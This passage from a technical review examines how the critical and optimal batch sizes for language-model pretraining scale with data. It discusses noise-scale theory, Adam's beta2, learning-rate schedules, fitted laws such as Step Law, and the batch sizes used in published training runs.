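Both exponents are greater than one. The important quantity is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, T = ηD/B, which measures how far training can move the weights. Gradient descent learns direction i once T times its variance reaches about one, so it learns roughly the first k = T^(1/p) directions. This leaves two sources of error. The unlearned directions contribute about k^(1−q), and noise in the learned ones contributes about k/D. When q lies between p and 2p + 1, the total is approximately

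$$\text{error}\approx T^{(1-q)/p}+\frac{T^{1/p}}{D}$$

The first term falls as T rises, and the second grows. They are equal at T = D^(p/q), which gives the lowest error up to a constant factor. A small batch with a low learning rate can reach this T, and so can a large batch with a high one. Stability limits the learning rate to some constant, however, so the largest batch that still reaches the best T is

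$$B^*\approx\frac{D}{T}=D^{1-p/q}$$

With p = 2 and q = 4, the critical batch size grows as the square root of the data, so four times as much data allows twice the batch size and requires twice as many steps. More data reduces the noise in the learned directions, which makes it worthwhile to train further and learn more directions. But the best T grows more slowly than D, so the remaining data can go into larger batches.

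The exponent depends on p and q. If q is no greater than p, the slow directions matter so much that training needs as many steps as possible, and the critical batch size stays at one. If q is greater than 2p + 1, the exponent is (p + 1)/(2p + 1), which is 0.6 for p = 2. The paper's informal summary gives a range of zero to one half, but the full result allows values up to nearly two thirds. The theory shows why the critical batch size can grow with data, but it doesn't predict the measured exponents because nobody has derived p and q for a transformer trained on text.

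It also defines the critical batch size more loosely than the experiments do, as the largest batch size for which the error falls at the best possible rate as data increases, ignoring constant factors. A batch size that always needed twice as many examples to reach the same error would still qualify. The model leaves out Adam, learning-rate decay and layers that learn their own features, all of which could change the exponent.

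### Continued growth or a plateau?

Merrill and colleagues found that OLMo's critical batch size leveled off at about 16.8 million tokens, whereas a power law in data would have it grow without limit. Their results also indicate that model size matters little, since the curves for 1 billion and 7 billion parameters looked similar. They were unsure whether the pattern they saw would produce the square-root growth found in the other studies.

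For a run of 600 billion tokens, the law of Zhang and colleagues gives a critical batch size of 6.1 million tokens. The law of Bergsma and colleagues, which uses a higher threshold, gives 26.7 million. The plateau lies between these values, so the methods agree on the order of magnitude. Closer agreement would mean little, because the OLMo test used a different criterion from either law. The law of Zhang and colleagues is also based on runs of at most 24.6 billion tokens, and the run considered here is 24 times as long.

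The two kinds of measurement also describe different things. The laws give one batch size for an entire run, including its early part, when only small batches are efficient. Branching from a checkpoint gives the limit at one moment. The 2018 theory connects them. If b(t) is the critical batch size after t tokens of small-batch training, the minimum number of steps is the integral of 1/b(t), and the value for the whole run is

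$$B_{\text{crit}}(D)=\frac{D}{\int_0^D \frac{dt}{b(t)}}$$

Suppose that b(t) grows as the square root of t and reaches 16.8 million after 210 billion tokens, about where the OLMo curves flatten. The table compares a plateau from that point on with continued growth:

| Training tokens | Whole-run value with a plateau | Whole-run value with continued growth |
|---|---|---|
| 600 billion | 12.4 million | 14.2 million |
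| 6 trillion | 16.2 million | 44.9 million |

At 600 billion tokens, the two cases differ by only 14%, far less than the effect of choosing another threshold. The branching data can't clearly separate them either. A law with an exponent of 0.47 predicts that the critical batch size rises by about 50% between 210 and 503 billion tokens, but the OLMo experiment could have missed a rise of that size because its batch sizes were widely spaced.

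At 6 trillion tokens, the difference is nearly a factor of three. Bergsma and colleagues compared several batch sizes only for token budgets up to about 140 billion, so their data don't reach the range where a plateau would show. Each of their runs also lowered its learning rate to zero by the end, which raises the noise scale, while the learning rate in the OLMo branches was still high. This difference could matter at any scale, so a checkpoint taken late in a long run may have a smaller critical batch size than a finished run on the same number of tokens.

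## Why is the smallest batch not always the best?

The 2018 theory has no penalty for small batches, so it implies an optimal batch of one. But in sweeps at a fixed token budget, the loss usually falls as the batch shrinks, reaches a minimum and then rises again.

The 610-million-parameter sweep by Bergsma and colleagues, mentioned earlier, is a clear example. At each batch size, they trained on about 12 billion tokens with default settings, with a tuned learning rate, and with a tuned weight decay. The final losses were:

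| Sequences per step | Tokens per step | Default settings | Learning rate tuned | Weight decay tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 129,024 | 2.595 | 2.583 | 2.579 |
| 126 | 258,048 | 2.570 | 2.570 | 2.565 |
| 252 | 516,096 | 2.563 | 2.563 | 2.563 |
| 504 | 1,032,192 | 2.573 | 2.571 | 2.570 |
| 1,008 | 2,064,384 | 2.599 | 2.597 | 2.592 |

In repeated runs of a smaller model, the standard deviation of the loss was below 0.003. The batches of 126 and 252 sequences are therefore practically tied, but the 0.016 increase in loss at 63 sequences is too large to be due to chance.

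The law fitted by Bergsma and colleagues gives a critical batch size of about 4.4 million tokens for this much data. With that value, the hyperbola predicts that a run with 63 sequences per step needs 8% fewer tokens than one with 252. But the run with 63 had a loss 0.016 higher, which means it needs about 11% more tokens by the refitted Chinchilla formula quoted earlier. The theory is therefore wrong by about a fifth of the token budget at this batch size, although the formula comes from other data and the figure is rough.

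The smallest batch may do worse because other settings are poorly tuned for it. In the top row of the table, it is 0.032 worse than the best batch with default settings. Tuning the learning rate reduces this gap to 0.020, and tuning the weight decay instead reduces it to 0.016. If adjusting one setting removes half the gap, adjusting others might remove the rest. Bergsma and colleagues suspected two Adam settings that they had kept constant, but found it hard to justify more experiments on batches they were unlikely to use at scale.

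### Adam's memory

Those two settings, β₁ and β₂, control how far back Adam's running averages reach:

$$m_t=\beta_1 m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)\,g_t,\qquad v_t=\beta_2 v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

Adam moves each parameter in proportion to m/√v. Developers of language models often set β₂ to 0.95, which halves the weight of an old gradient in v every 13.5 steps. Those steps cover 7.1 million tokens with a batch of 524,288 tokens, but only 111,000 tokens with a batch of 8,192. With the smaller batch, if a word occurs once in a million tokens, the weight of its last gradient in v halves about nine times before the word occurs again.

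A lower learning rate can't always make up for such a short memory. Suppose nine out of ten tokens give a parameter a gradient of +1 and the tenth gives −19. The mean is −1, so training should raise the parameter. If each batch is one token and v covers only the current step, Adam without momentum divides every gradient by its own size, which makes all steps equally large. The parameter moves down in nine steps out of ten, and a lower learning rate only slows its movement in the wrong direction. With a long memory, v stays near 37, the mean squared gradient, so Adam divides every gradient by about 6.1 and the parameter moves in the right direction on average. A large batch would also solve the problem, because it averages the gradients before Adam rescales them.

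In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) ran a sweep of 642 runs on models of 5 to 221 million parameters. Small batches did poorly at first, with β₂ = 0.95, but improved when they added 0.99 and 0.999 to the sweep. With 0.95 alone, the best batch size stopped shrinking for the smallest models, which would have distorted any rule fitted to the results. Even with the larger values, the best batch size was still in the middle of the range, and they suggested that further tuning might be needed.

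Zhang and colleagues also found that β₂ values from 0.99 to 0.9995 substantially improve training with batches below 262,000 tokens. As they increased the batch from 64 to 1,024 sequences (about 33,000 to 524,000 tokens), each doubling roughly halved the steps needed to reach the target loss. All the batch sizes therefore needed nearly the same number of tokens, with no clear disadvantage for the smallest, though they may have differed by several percent because the halving was only approximate.

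Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, turned the adjustment into a rule. They keep the half-life of v constant in tokens, so a change of batch size from B to B′ requires

$$\beta_2'=\beta_2^{\,B'/B}$$

Going from 524,288 to 8,192 tokens per step, for example, changes β₂ from 0.95 to 0.9992. They first trained a 30-million-parameter model on 600 million tokens, with batches from one to 4,096 sequences of 512 tokens. For each batch size they tuned the learning rate and both β values together. The loss was lowest with one sequence per step, or more than a million steps of 512 tokens each. The same was true of the three other optimizers they tested, including plain gradient descent without momentum.

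Marek and colleagues then repeated a 2024 experiment in which Lechao Xiao had found a U-shaped curve. Xiao had trained a model with 19 million non-embedding parameters and tuned only the learning rate. With β₂ = 0.95, batches of 16 and 32 sequences did worse than batches of 128 and 256. Marek and colleagues reproduced this result, but when they changed β₂ by their rule, without tuning anything else, the small batches did as well as the larger ones.

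Their evidence at larger scales is more limited. With 124 million parameters and tuned learning rates, Adam reached about the same loss with one sequence per step as with 512. With 1.3 billion parameters, one sequence per step gave a lower loss, but the run with 512 sequences used standard published settings instead of tuned ones. Both tests compare only the two ends of the range, so they show that tiny batches can train well but don't rule out a lower loss at an intermediate size, such as 64 sequences.

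### A learning rate that stays constant

Zhou and colleagues found a different reason for small batches to fall behind. Many developers now use a warmup-stable-decay schedule, which holds the learning rate constant for most of training. Zhou and colleagues used this schedule to train models of 122 million to 1 billion parameters, with batches from about 64,000 to 7.5 million tokens. At first the smaller batch had the lower loss for the same number of tokens, as the theory predicts, but later in training the larger batch had the lower loss.

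The crossing follows from the same expansion that gives the noise scale. If the curvature is h in every direction, a step with learning rate η lowers the expected loss by

$$\eta|G|^2\left[1-\frac{\eta h}{2}\left(1+\frac{B_{\text{noise}}}{B}\right)\right]$$

When ηh is small, this is positive only if the batch is larger than

$$B_{\min}\approx\tfrac12\,\eta h\,B_{\text{noise}}$$

Below a minimum batch size, B_min, gradient noise undoes more progress than each step makes. The noise scale grows during training, so B_min grows too and eventually reaches any constant batch size, reaching smaller ones sooner. Zhou and colleagues derive this minimum with the curvature set to one.

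The same formula gives the token cost. Let S_min be the number of steps that a noiseless gradient would need at this learning rate, and treat the noise scale as constant for the moment. Then

$$S=S_{\min}\,\frac{B}{B-B_{\min}},\qquad D=BS=S_{\min}\,\frac{B^2}{B-B_{\min}}$$

The token count D grows without limit as the batch size B falls toward B_min, and it grows in proportion to B for very large batches. It is lowest at exactly twice the minimum batch, where B = ηhB_noise. In units of S_min × B_min, D is 6.25 at 1.25 times the minimum batch, 4 at twice, 5.3 at four times, and 17 at sixteen times.

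This optimum depends on the learning rate. Solving for η gives η = B/(hB_noise), which is the 2018 formula for the best learning rate when the batch is much smaller than the noise scale. A sweep at one learning rate therefore finds the best batch size for that learning rate. Halving η would halve the best batch size, and the run would need the same number of tokens, because S_min doubles while B_min halves. Zhou and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0006 for every batch size and list this as a limitation. Their crossing curves are a good reason not to apply the hyperbola to training at a constant learning rate, but they don't contradict the 2018 derivation, which assumes the best learning rate at every step.

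Zhou and colleagues fit their data with a three-part curve instead of the hyperbola. With few steps and huge batches, D falls as 1/(S − S_min) plus a constant. In the middle, D follows a parabola whose lowest point gives the optimal batch size. With many steps, D rises along a straight line whose slope is the minimum batch size. The optimal and minimum batch sizes both increase as the target loss falls.

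The curve fits well, but it has six free parameters even after its parts are required to join smoothly, while the hyperbola has two. The team fitted it to at most 13 batch sizes per model, and used a parabola for the middle part because they had no formula for it. The fit is therefore stronger evidence that a minimum exists than that the curve has this particular shape.

Lowering the learning rate at the end of training should help small batches most, since it removes loss caused by noise. Two sweeps of similar length support this. Porian and colleagues trained a model of 901 million parameters on 14 billion tokens with a constant learning rate, and Bergsma and colleagues lowered theirs to zero. The table shows how much the loss rose when the batch was half or double the best size:

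| Learning rate | Best batch, in tokens | Half the best batch | Double the best batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1,310,720 | +0.027 | +0.011 |
| Lowered to zero | 516,096 | +0.002 | +0.007 |

With a constant learning rate, the penalty for halving the batch is much larger, the penalty for doubling it is only slightly larger, and the best batch is 2.5 times as large. The two studies also differ in other ways, including their data and weight decay, but both used β₂ = 0.95 in these runs. A constant learning rate cannot be the whole explanation, because the penalty at 63 sequences persisted when the learning rate fell to zero.

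### Separate terms for batch size and steps

A third explanation comes from optimization theory, and it allows for a penalty even at the best learning rate. Schaipp cites a bound by Shulgin and colleagues (2026) for methods whose steps have a set length, such as sign descent. With the best constant learning rate, and up to constant factors, the expected loss exceeds its lowest possible value by at most

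$$\frac{1}{\sqrt B}+\frac{1}{\sqrt S}$$

Taking more steps reduces only the second term. The first falls only with a larger batch, as in the example with gradients of +1 and −19, where no number of small steps in the wrong direction would help. This bound is an upper limit on the loss, and a real run may do better.

Schaipp's three-term law, L = E + A/N^α + F/B^β + G/S^γ, keeps this form but has fitted exponents and a term for model size. Finding the optimal batch size takes two steps. With a fixed token budget, S = D/B, so the part of the loss that depends on the batch is

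$$\frac{F}{B^\beta}+\frac{G\,B^\gamma}{D^\gamma}$$

The first term falls as the batch grows, and the second rises because the run has fewer steps. Setting the derivative with respect to B to zero gives βF/B^β = γGB^γ/D^γ, and therefore

$$B_{\text{opt}}=\left(\frac{\beta F}{\gamma G}\right)^{\frac{1}{\beta+\gamma}}D^{\frac{\gamma}{\beta+\gamma}}$$

B_opt does not depend on model size N. Substituting it back into the law gives a Chinchilla formula, in which the loss depends only on N and D, and the exponent of D is βγ/(β+γ).

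Schaipp fitted the seven parameters to 246 combinations of model size, batch size and token budget from the sweep by Li and colleagues, using the best learning rate for each. The fitted exponents were β = 0.139 and γ = 0.182. The resulting rule gives an optimal batch size of about 305,000 tokens for a budget of 10 billion, and is almost the same as the rule Li and colleagues fitted directly to the best batch sizes.

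Fitting the law also takes fewer runs, because the fit uses results from batch sizes that are not the best. With only two randomly chosen batch sizes for each model and budget, the fit gave an exponent of 0.555 for the growth of B_opt with data, compared with 0.566 from the full set. A direct fit to the better of the two batch sizes gave 0.210.

The law's predicted loss values are less reliable. At a budget of 10 billion tokens, the law predicts that using either a quarter of the optimal batch size or four times the optimal size raises the loss by about 0.036. Bergsma and colleagues measured increases of 0.016 and 0.029, respectively. The law's average error on the data used to fit it is 0.016, as large as the measured penalty for the smaller batch. Schaipp therefore fits a separate curve for each model size and token budget to find how far the batch size can be from the optimum. The largest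 batch size that wastes no more than 5% of the compute is about four times the smallest, which agrees with the near-tie between 126 and 504 sequences in the first table.

A more serious caveat is that the fit put E, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters, batch size and steps, at practically zero, when it should be well above zero. On a second, unpublished dataset, E was 0.26. The other terms must therefore include loss that no training could remove. The fit attributes 0.85 of the loss to gradient noise at the optimal batch for 10 billion tokens, which is not credible when changing the batch by a factor of four changes the measured loss by only a few hundredths. When Schaipp raised E to 0.73, the rule for the optimal batch size hardly changed, so the location of the minimum is much better established than the size of the noise term that is supposed to cause it.

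Schaipp also discusses a modified hyperbola by von Rütte and colleagues (2026), which has a minimum batch size instead of a minimum number of tokens:

$$\left[\left(\frac{S}{S_{\min}}\right)^{a}-1\right]\left[\left(\frac{B}{B_{\min}}\right)^{a}-1\right]=1$$

For a fixed target loss, the three-term law becomes this equation if β and γ both equal a. If a is also 1, it becomes the formula for a constant learning rate, S = S_min B/(B − B_min). All three descriptions therefore share the assumption that each target loss requires some minimum batch size, however many steps the run takes, whereas the 2018 hyperbola has no such minimum.

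### How much remains after tuning?

The loss may not have a minimum at an intermediate batch size once every other setting is adjusted to fit the batch size. We can replace each step of a large-batch run with k steps on batches k times smaller, and replace β₁ and β₂ with their kth roots so that both of Adam's averages cover the same tokens as before. If the parameters barely move during the k steps, the small gradients add up to the large one. The small gradients are noisier, which makes v, Adam's average of squared gradients, about k times as large. As long as noise dominates every gradient, this factor is the same for all parameters, and one change to the learning rate corrects for it. Weight decay per step must also shrink by a factor of k. The small-batch run then nearly copies the large-batch run, so its loss should be nearly the same.

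By this argument, the left side of the curve should be flat after full tuning, at least for batches well below the noise scale. The sweep of the 30-million-parameter model is consistent with this, and it is the only one here that tuned the learning rate and both β values at every batch size. Zhang and colleagues also found that the number of tokens needed was nearly constant when they used a larger β₂ and averaged parameters. The sweeps with a clear minimum all left a setting untuned. Bergsma and colleagues kept β₂ at 0.95, Zhou and colleagues kept one learning rate, and Porian and colleagues tuned β₂ but never lowered the learning rate.

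Marek and colleagues suggest that small batches do well because language models stop training far from a minimum of the loss, and they expect larger batches to be better closer to one. Their main sweep used 20 tokens per parameter, while many current models train on far more and may get closer to a minimum. Rounding can also hurt training with tiny batches, which call for small changes to the parameters. In the common 16-bit format bfloat16, a change of less than about 0.2% of a parameter's value disappears when the computer rounds to the nearest number the format can represent. In fine-tuning experiments with bfloat16 parameters, Marek and colleagues rounded up or down at random, so that small changes are preserved on average.

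For the 610-million-parameter model, the penalty left after tuning the weight decay is 0.016 at a quarter of the best batch size, and part of that probably comes from β₂. The minimum still exists for a developer who keeps β₂ at 0.95, as many do. Nobody has yet repeated this sweep with an adjusted β₂. For a batch of 63 sequences, the constant half-life rule would raise β₂ from 0.95 to 0.987. One run would take about six hours on the machine that Bergsma and colleagues used.

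### Training repeatedly on the same text

Small and large batches differ in another way when a model trains on the same text many times. The model can memorize the text, so that its training loss keeps falling while its loss on new text rises. This is called overfitting, and anything that counteracts it is called regularization. Almost no overfitting occurs when the model trains on fresh text in a single pass.

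*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* reports a U-shaped curve of loss against batch size for this case. Sewon Min trained models of 153 million, 474 million and 1.5 billion parameters on one billion tokens, and tuned the learning rate, weight decay and number of passes for each batch size. All three had their lowest validation loss, measured on text kept out of training, near 64 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or 262,144 tokens. For the largest model, the loss was 2.977 at this batch size and 3.124 at 512 sequences. The best batch size was the same for three separately drawn sets of one billion tokens, and the losses differed by about 0.001.

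Min attributes the smaller batch's advantage over larger ones to gradient noise, which seems to act as regularization. The main evidence comes from training and validation loss. Early on, the run with batches of 512 sequences had a higher training loss than the run with batches of 64, because it had taken fewer steps. Later its training loss fell below the other run's, but its validation loss stayed higher and eventually rose. Too few steps can't explain why the model fit its training text better but new text worse. The smaller batch also made more passes over the data useful. Tuning the batch size raised the best number of passes from 8 to 20 for the largest model and from 40 to 112 for the smallest.

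If noise acts as regularization, it should be less useful when other kinds of regularization are added. Min tested this by packing the documents into new sequences on every pass, sharing one set of parameters between the input and output vocabularies, and applying weight decay to those parameters. For the largest model, these changes lowered the loss by 0.031 at 64 sequences and by 0.094 at 512, so the gap between the two batch sizes shrank from 0.147 to 0.084. For the two smaller models, the best batch size doubled to 128 sequences. Larger batches also worked better with larger pools of unique text, which are harder to overfit.

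With batches of 16 sequences, the model overfitted more than with 64, probably because it took four times as many steps per pass over the data. Late in training, its training loss was lower but its validation loss was higher. Smaller batches also make the gradient noisier, but noise doesn't explain why batches below 64 sequences did worse, given the lower training loss with 16. Min kept β₂ at 0.95, which is also an unlikely cause because a β₂ that hindered training should have raised the training loss.

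The most direct test would be to add noise to the gradients of a large batch and see whether the validation loss improves. Min tried this, but the gradients repeatedly spiked and training never became stable.

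## Why do reported optima lie near a few hundred thousand tokens?

The optimal batch size grows with the token budget, and few researchers have the compute for a full sweep at budgets much beyond the range of 5 to 50 billion tokens. In that range, the formula that Li and colleagues fitted to their sweep gives optimal batch sizes between 200,000 and 750,000 tokens. For the budgets of the largest runs, it gives tens of millions.

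They call the formula Step Law:

$$B_{\text{opt}}=0.58\,D^{0.571}$$

Three other published laws give the optimum as a power of the data, D, or the compute, C. The three-term law that Schaipp fitted implies 0.667 × D^0.566. Bergsma and colleagues found 0.0306 × D^0.383 in sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 62.7 × D^0.383 in tokens. The DeepSeek law is 0.292 × C^0.3271. Because C = 6ND, its optimum depends on the model size, N, as well as on D. The table shows all four laws in millions of tokens, with the DeepSeek law calculated for a model of one billion parameters and for models that grow with the data at 20 tokens per parameter.

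| Training tokens | Step Law | Schaipp | Bergsma and colleagues | DeepSeek law, 1 billion parameters | DeepSeek law, 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| 10 billion | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| 100 billion | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| 1 trillion | 4.1 | 4.1 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 14 |
| 15 trillion | 19 | 19 | 7.0 | 9.4 | 82 |

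For training on 10 billion tokens, every law gives an optimal batch size of a few hundred thousand tokens. The highest value is less than three times the lowest, but at 15 trillion training tokens it is nearly twelve times the lowest. The first two columns match closely because Schaipp used the training runs behind Step Law, so they count as one piece of evidence.

### How researchers fitted the laws

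Li and colleagues trained about 3,700 models on roughly 100 trillion tokens in total, which took nearly one million GPU-hours. Their standard grid combined eight batch sizes, each double the last, with eight learning rates. They used AdamW, sequences of 2,048 tokens and a learning rate that fell to 0.00001 by the end of each run.

For each combination of model size and token budget, they looked for the batch size and learning rate with the lowest loss. A power law becomes a straight line when both quantities are logarithms:

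$$\log B_{\text{opt}}=\log d+\gamma\log D$$

They fitted this line by least squares to 1,000 random resamples of their results and averaged the coefficients, which gave d = 0.58 and γ = 0.571. The best batch size hardly changed with model size, so the formula contains only D.

As a test, Li and colleagues held back the largest case, one billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, and trained 120 models there. The batch size and learning rate from their formulas gave a loss 0.09% above the lowest in that grid, compared with 0.93% for the DeepSeek formulas. But the learning rates also differed, with DeepSeek's about half of Li and colleagues'. The two batch sizes, 1.9 and 1.1 million tokens, are much less than a factor of four apart, so batch size probably explains only a small part of the difference in loss.

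Bi, Chen and colleagues (2024) published the DeepSeek law in *DeepSeek LLM*, a report on models of 7 billion and 67 billion parameters. They trained small models with many batch sizes and learning rates, on compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 2 × 10¹⁹ operations. At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest budget is enough for about 8 billion tokens. They counted a setting as near-optimal if its error was within 0.25% of the lowest, and fitted a power law in compute to the near-optimal settings. This tolerance is generous enough that all four batch sizes from 256,000 to two million tokens would pass in the 10.4-billion-token sweep from *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization*.

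Using compute as the variable makes the DeepSeek law ambiguous, because the batch grows as D^0.33 at a fixed model size but as D^0.65 at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. Li and colleagues trained models with 215 million parameters on 100 billion tokens and models with 1.07 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens. Both configurations take the same compute, so the DeepSeek law gives a batch size of 1.1 million tokens for each, while Step Law gives 1.1 million for the first and 0.44 million for the second.

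The evidence favors data over compute as the predictor of optimal batch size. Bergsma and colleagues found that their best batch sizes fell on a single line when plotted against data, but on separate lines for different ratios of tokens to parameters when plotted against compute. Bi and colleagues had also noticed that the best settings shifted slightly between models trained with equal compute but divided differently between model size and data. For modern model sizes, Bergsma and colleagues found that the DeepSeek law mostly gives values between their own optimal and critical batch sizes. A developer who follows it would therefore train somewhat faster and use somewhat more data than at the optimum.

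### Why so many sweeps give similar answers

Most sweeps are done at small budgets because larger ones take too much compute. The 120 test runs on 100 billion tokens each processed a total of 12 trillion tokens, for a model of only one billion parameters. A grid of 64 runs with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens each would take 4.6 × 10²⁵ operations, more than the 3.8 × 10²⁵ used to train the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens.

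The optimal batch size grows slowly across the training budgets that researchers can afford. Ten times as much data raises it 3.7-fold under Step Law and 2.4-fold under the law of Bergsma and colleagues. The loss also changes little near the optimum. By Schaipp's estimate, any batch from about half to twice the optimum wastes at most 5% of the compute. Under Step Law, a batch of 400,000 tokens stays within this range for every budget from 5 to 57 billion tokens.

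The sweep in *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* shows how hard it can be to locate the minimum at all. With 208 million parameters, 10.4 billion tokens and a tuned learning rate, the losses were:

| Tokens per batch | Lowest loss |
|---|---|
| 256,000 | 2.4711 |
| 512,000 | 2.4697 |
| 1 million | 2.4700 |
| 2 million | 2.4741 |

The best two losses differ by 0.0003, less than the team's estimated error of about 0.001 for losses fitted this way. Doubling the training data for the same model lowered the loss by 0.055, so the extra loss of 0.0044 at two million tokens is equivalent to training on roughly 5% less data. Reporting the optimum as "512,000 tokens" would be correct but would suggest far more precision than the data allow. The minimum was narrower in the AdamW sweep by Bergsma and colleagues at a similar budget.

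Testing only widely spaced batch sizes also makes reported optima look more alike. Li and colleagues trained 16 differently shaped models of about 400 million parameters on 8 billion tokens. The best batch size was 262,144 tokens for twelve of them and 131,072 for the other four. When each batch size tested is double the previous one, any true optimum between about 185,000 and 371,000 tokens will usually appear as 262,144. Under Step Law, optima in that range correspond to training budgets of 4.4 to 14.7 billion tokens, so two studies can differ more than threefold in training data and still report the same optimum.

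Researchers may add to the concentration by copying one another's batch sizes, at least when they choose defaults. GPT-2 (2019) trained with 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or 524,288 tokens per batch. The smallest GPT-3 models used about the same number, as did the tutorial by Avesani and colleagues and the main runs of *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce*. According to *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, GPT-2 and three later open model families all used between 512 and 2,048 sequences per batch. Schaipp points out that the 2022 study behind the Chinchilla rule cites only "well-tested heuristics" as the basis for its batch sizes. A shared preference for powers of two could instead explain some of the repetition.

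Like Bergsma and colleagues, Li and colleagues kept Adam's β₂ at 0.95 for every batch size, so their measured optima may also be too high.

### Optima at much smaller budgets

If optima lie near a few hundred thousand tokens because of the training budgets typically used, much smaller budgets should have much smaller optima. Romanyukov, Novikov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* with models of about 250,000 to 2 million parameters. They trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic stories, with budgets from 8.4 million to 537 million tokens. For each model and budget, they tried many batch sizes and learning rates, fitted a curved surface to the losses and took its lowest point as the estimated optimum.

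The best batch was about 1,000 tokens at the smallest budget and between 47,000 and 58,000 at the largest. Model size again made no detectable difference. Step Law predicts 5,200 tokens at the smallest budget, about five times the measured optimum, and 56,000 at the largest, which is within the measured range. The close match at the largest budget is surprising because that budget is still well below any that Li and colleagues used to fit their law, and the text and tokenizer are also different.

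Over this range, the optimum grew much faster than Step Law predicts:

$$B_{\text{opt}}=0.00036\,D^{0.931}$$

Romanyukov and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.86 to 0.99 for the exponent. They used one random seed throughout, so the interval reflects variation between models and budgets but not between repeated runs. They also scaled the tested batch sizes with the budget, in factors of two, which would push the exponent toward one if some optima lay near the edge of the tested range. All four models had nearly the same optimum at the smallest budget, which could be a sign of this.

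Even if the steep slope is real, it can't continue far. At 15 trillion tokens, this formula would give a batch of about 670 million tokens, and the whole run would take only 22,500 steps. The exponent may fall as budgets grow, so a single power law could fit one range well and fail outside it.

### How uncertain are the laws at large budgets?

The same caution applies to Step Law above 100 billion tokens, the largest budget in its experiments. Using it for 15 trillion tokens extends it by a factor of 150. Schaipp refitted the optimal batch size to the same runs in several ways, and the resulting formulas agree closely only within the measured range:

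| Method | Exponent of D | Optimum at 10 billion tokens | Optimum at 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best batch sizes, all budgets | 0.584 | 0.33 million | 23 million |
| Best batch sizes, without the largest budget for each model size | 0.468 | 0.30 million | 9 million |
| Lowest point of a parabola through four batch sizes | 0.738 | about 0.5 million | about 100 million |
| Three-term law | 0.566 | 0.30 million | 19 million |

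Schaipp regards the parabola as the worst of these methods, so its result isn't a serious forecast. But even the mild change of leaving out the largest budgets cuts the prediction for 15 trillion tokens by more than half and brings the exponent closer to the 0.383 that Bergsma and colleagues found. Schaipp found slightly faster growth on a second set of runs, which used different values of β₂ for the larger models.

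Other laws differ even more. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* quotes one by Shuai and colleagues (2024), 6,420 × C^0.102, in which the batch grows very slowly with compute. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, it gives 0.75 million tokens, compared with 1.23 million from the DeepSeek law and 0.44 million from Step Law. At 15 trillion tokens and 20 tokens per parameter, it gives 2.8 million, about a thirtieth of the DeepSeek law's value.

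The optimal batch size also depends on the learning-rate schedule, not only on the amount of data. With a constant learning rate, Porian and colleagues found an optimum of 1.3 million tokens for training on 14 billion tokens, while Step Law gives 0.36 million for the same amount of data. The choice of schedule can thus move the optimum as much as a tenfold change in data would.

### Batch sizes in published runs

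Batch sizes in actual runs have risen along with token budgets. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper by Brown, Mann and colleagues, lists eight models from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The three smallest used 0.5 million tokens per batch and the largest used 3.2 million. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), from Meta, describes a final batch of 16 million tokens for the model with 405 billion parameters. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a final batch of 15,360 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or 62.9 million tokens. The Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 runs both started with smaller batches.

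The table compares Step Law with these runs, the two models in *DeepSeek LLM*, and three newer reports. The batch sizes for LLM-jp-4 are calculated from the number of tokens and steps in the first phase.

| Run | Training tokens | Tokens per batch | Step Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 125 million parameters | 300 billion | 0.5 million | 2.1 million |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 300 billion | 3.2 million | 2.1 million |
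| DeepSeek LLM, 7 billion parameters | 2 trillion | 9.4 million | 6.1 million |
| DeepSeek LLM, 67 billion parameters | 2 trillion | 18.9 million | 6.1 million |
| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | 15.6 trillion | 16 million | 20 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.8 trillion | 62.9 million | 19 million |
| Neurograf v1, 6 billion parameters | 131 billion | 2.1 million | 1.3 million |
| LLM-jp-4, two models | 6.3 trillion | 2.1 and 4.2 million | 12 million |
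| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 45 trillion | 100.6 million | 36 million |

The largest batch in the table is 200 times the smallest, but every run's batch is within a factor of six of Step Law's prediction. At these budgets, even the conservative law from Bergsma and colleagues gives more than a million tokens for the Neurograf run and about 7 million for Llama 3. Accounting for the amount of data removes most of the apparent excess in these large runs' batches, which would look dozens or hundreds of times too big if the optimum were assumed to stay at a few hundred thousand tokens.

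Some of these teams based their choice on measurements. OpenAI used the gradient noise scale to guide its choice of batch size for GPT-3. The batch size grew with model size even though all eight models trained on 300 billion tokens, whereas a law based on data alone would have given them all the same batch size. The pattern fits the law based on loss that Kaplan and colleagues published the same year.

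Bi and colleagues chose their batch sizes with the DeepSeek law. Taking C = 6ND, the law gives 9.2 and 19.3 million tokens for their two models, almost exactly what they used. But the larger model took about 40,000 times as much compute as the largest experiment used to fit the law, so the choice relied heavily on extrapolation.

*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* chose its batch size from its sweep at 10.4 billion training tokens. Because the loss changed so little with batch size, the paper used two million tokens per batch for all later runs, including one on nearly 200 billion tokens. Step Law gives an optimum of 1.6 million for that much data, so the two-million-token batch, which was above the optimum measured in the sweep, may have been close to the optimum for the larger run.

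Merrill and colleagues have more direct evidence for a large batch. In the full OLMo run described earlier, the batch grew to 16.8 million tokens.

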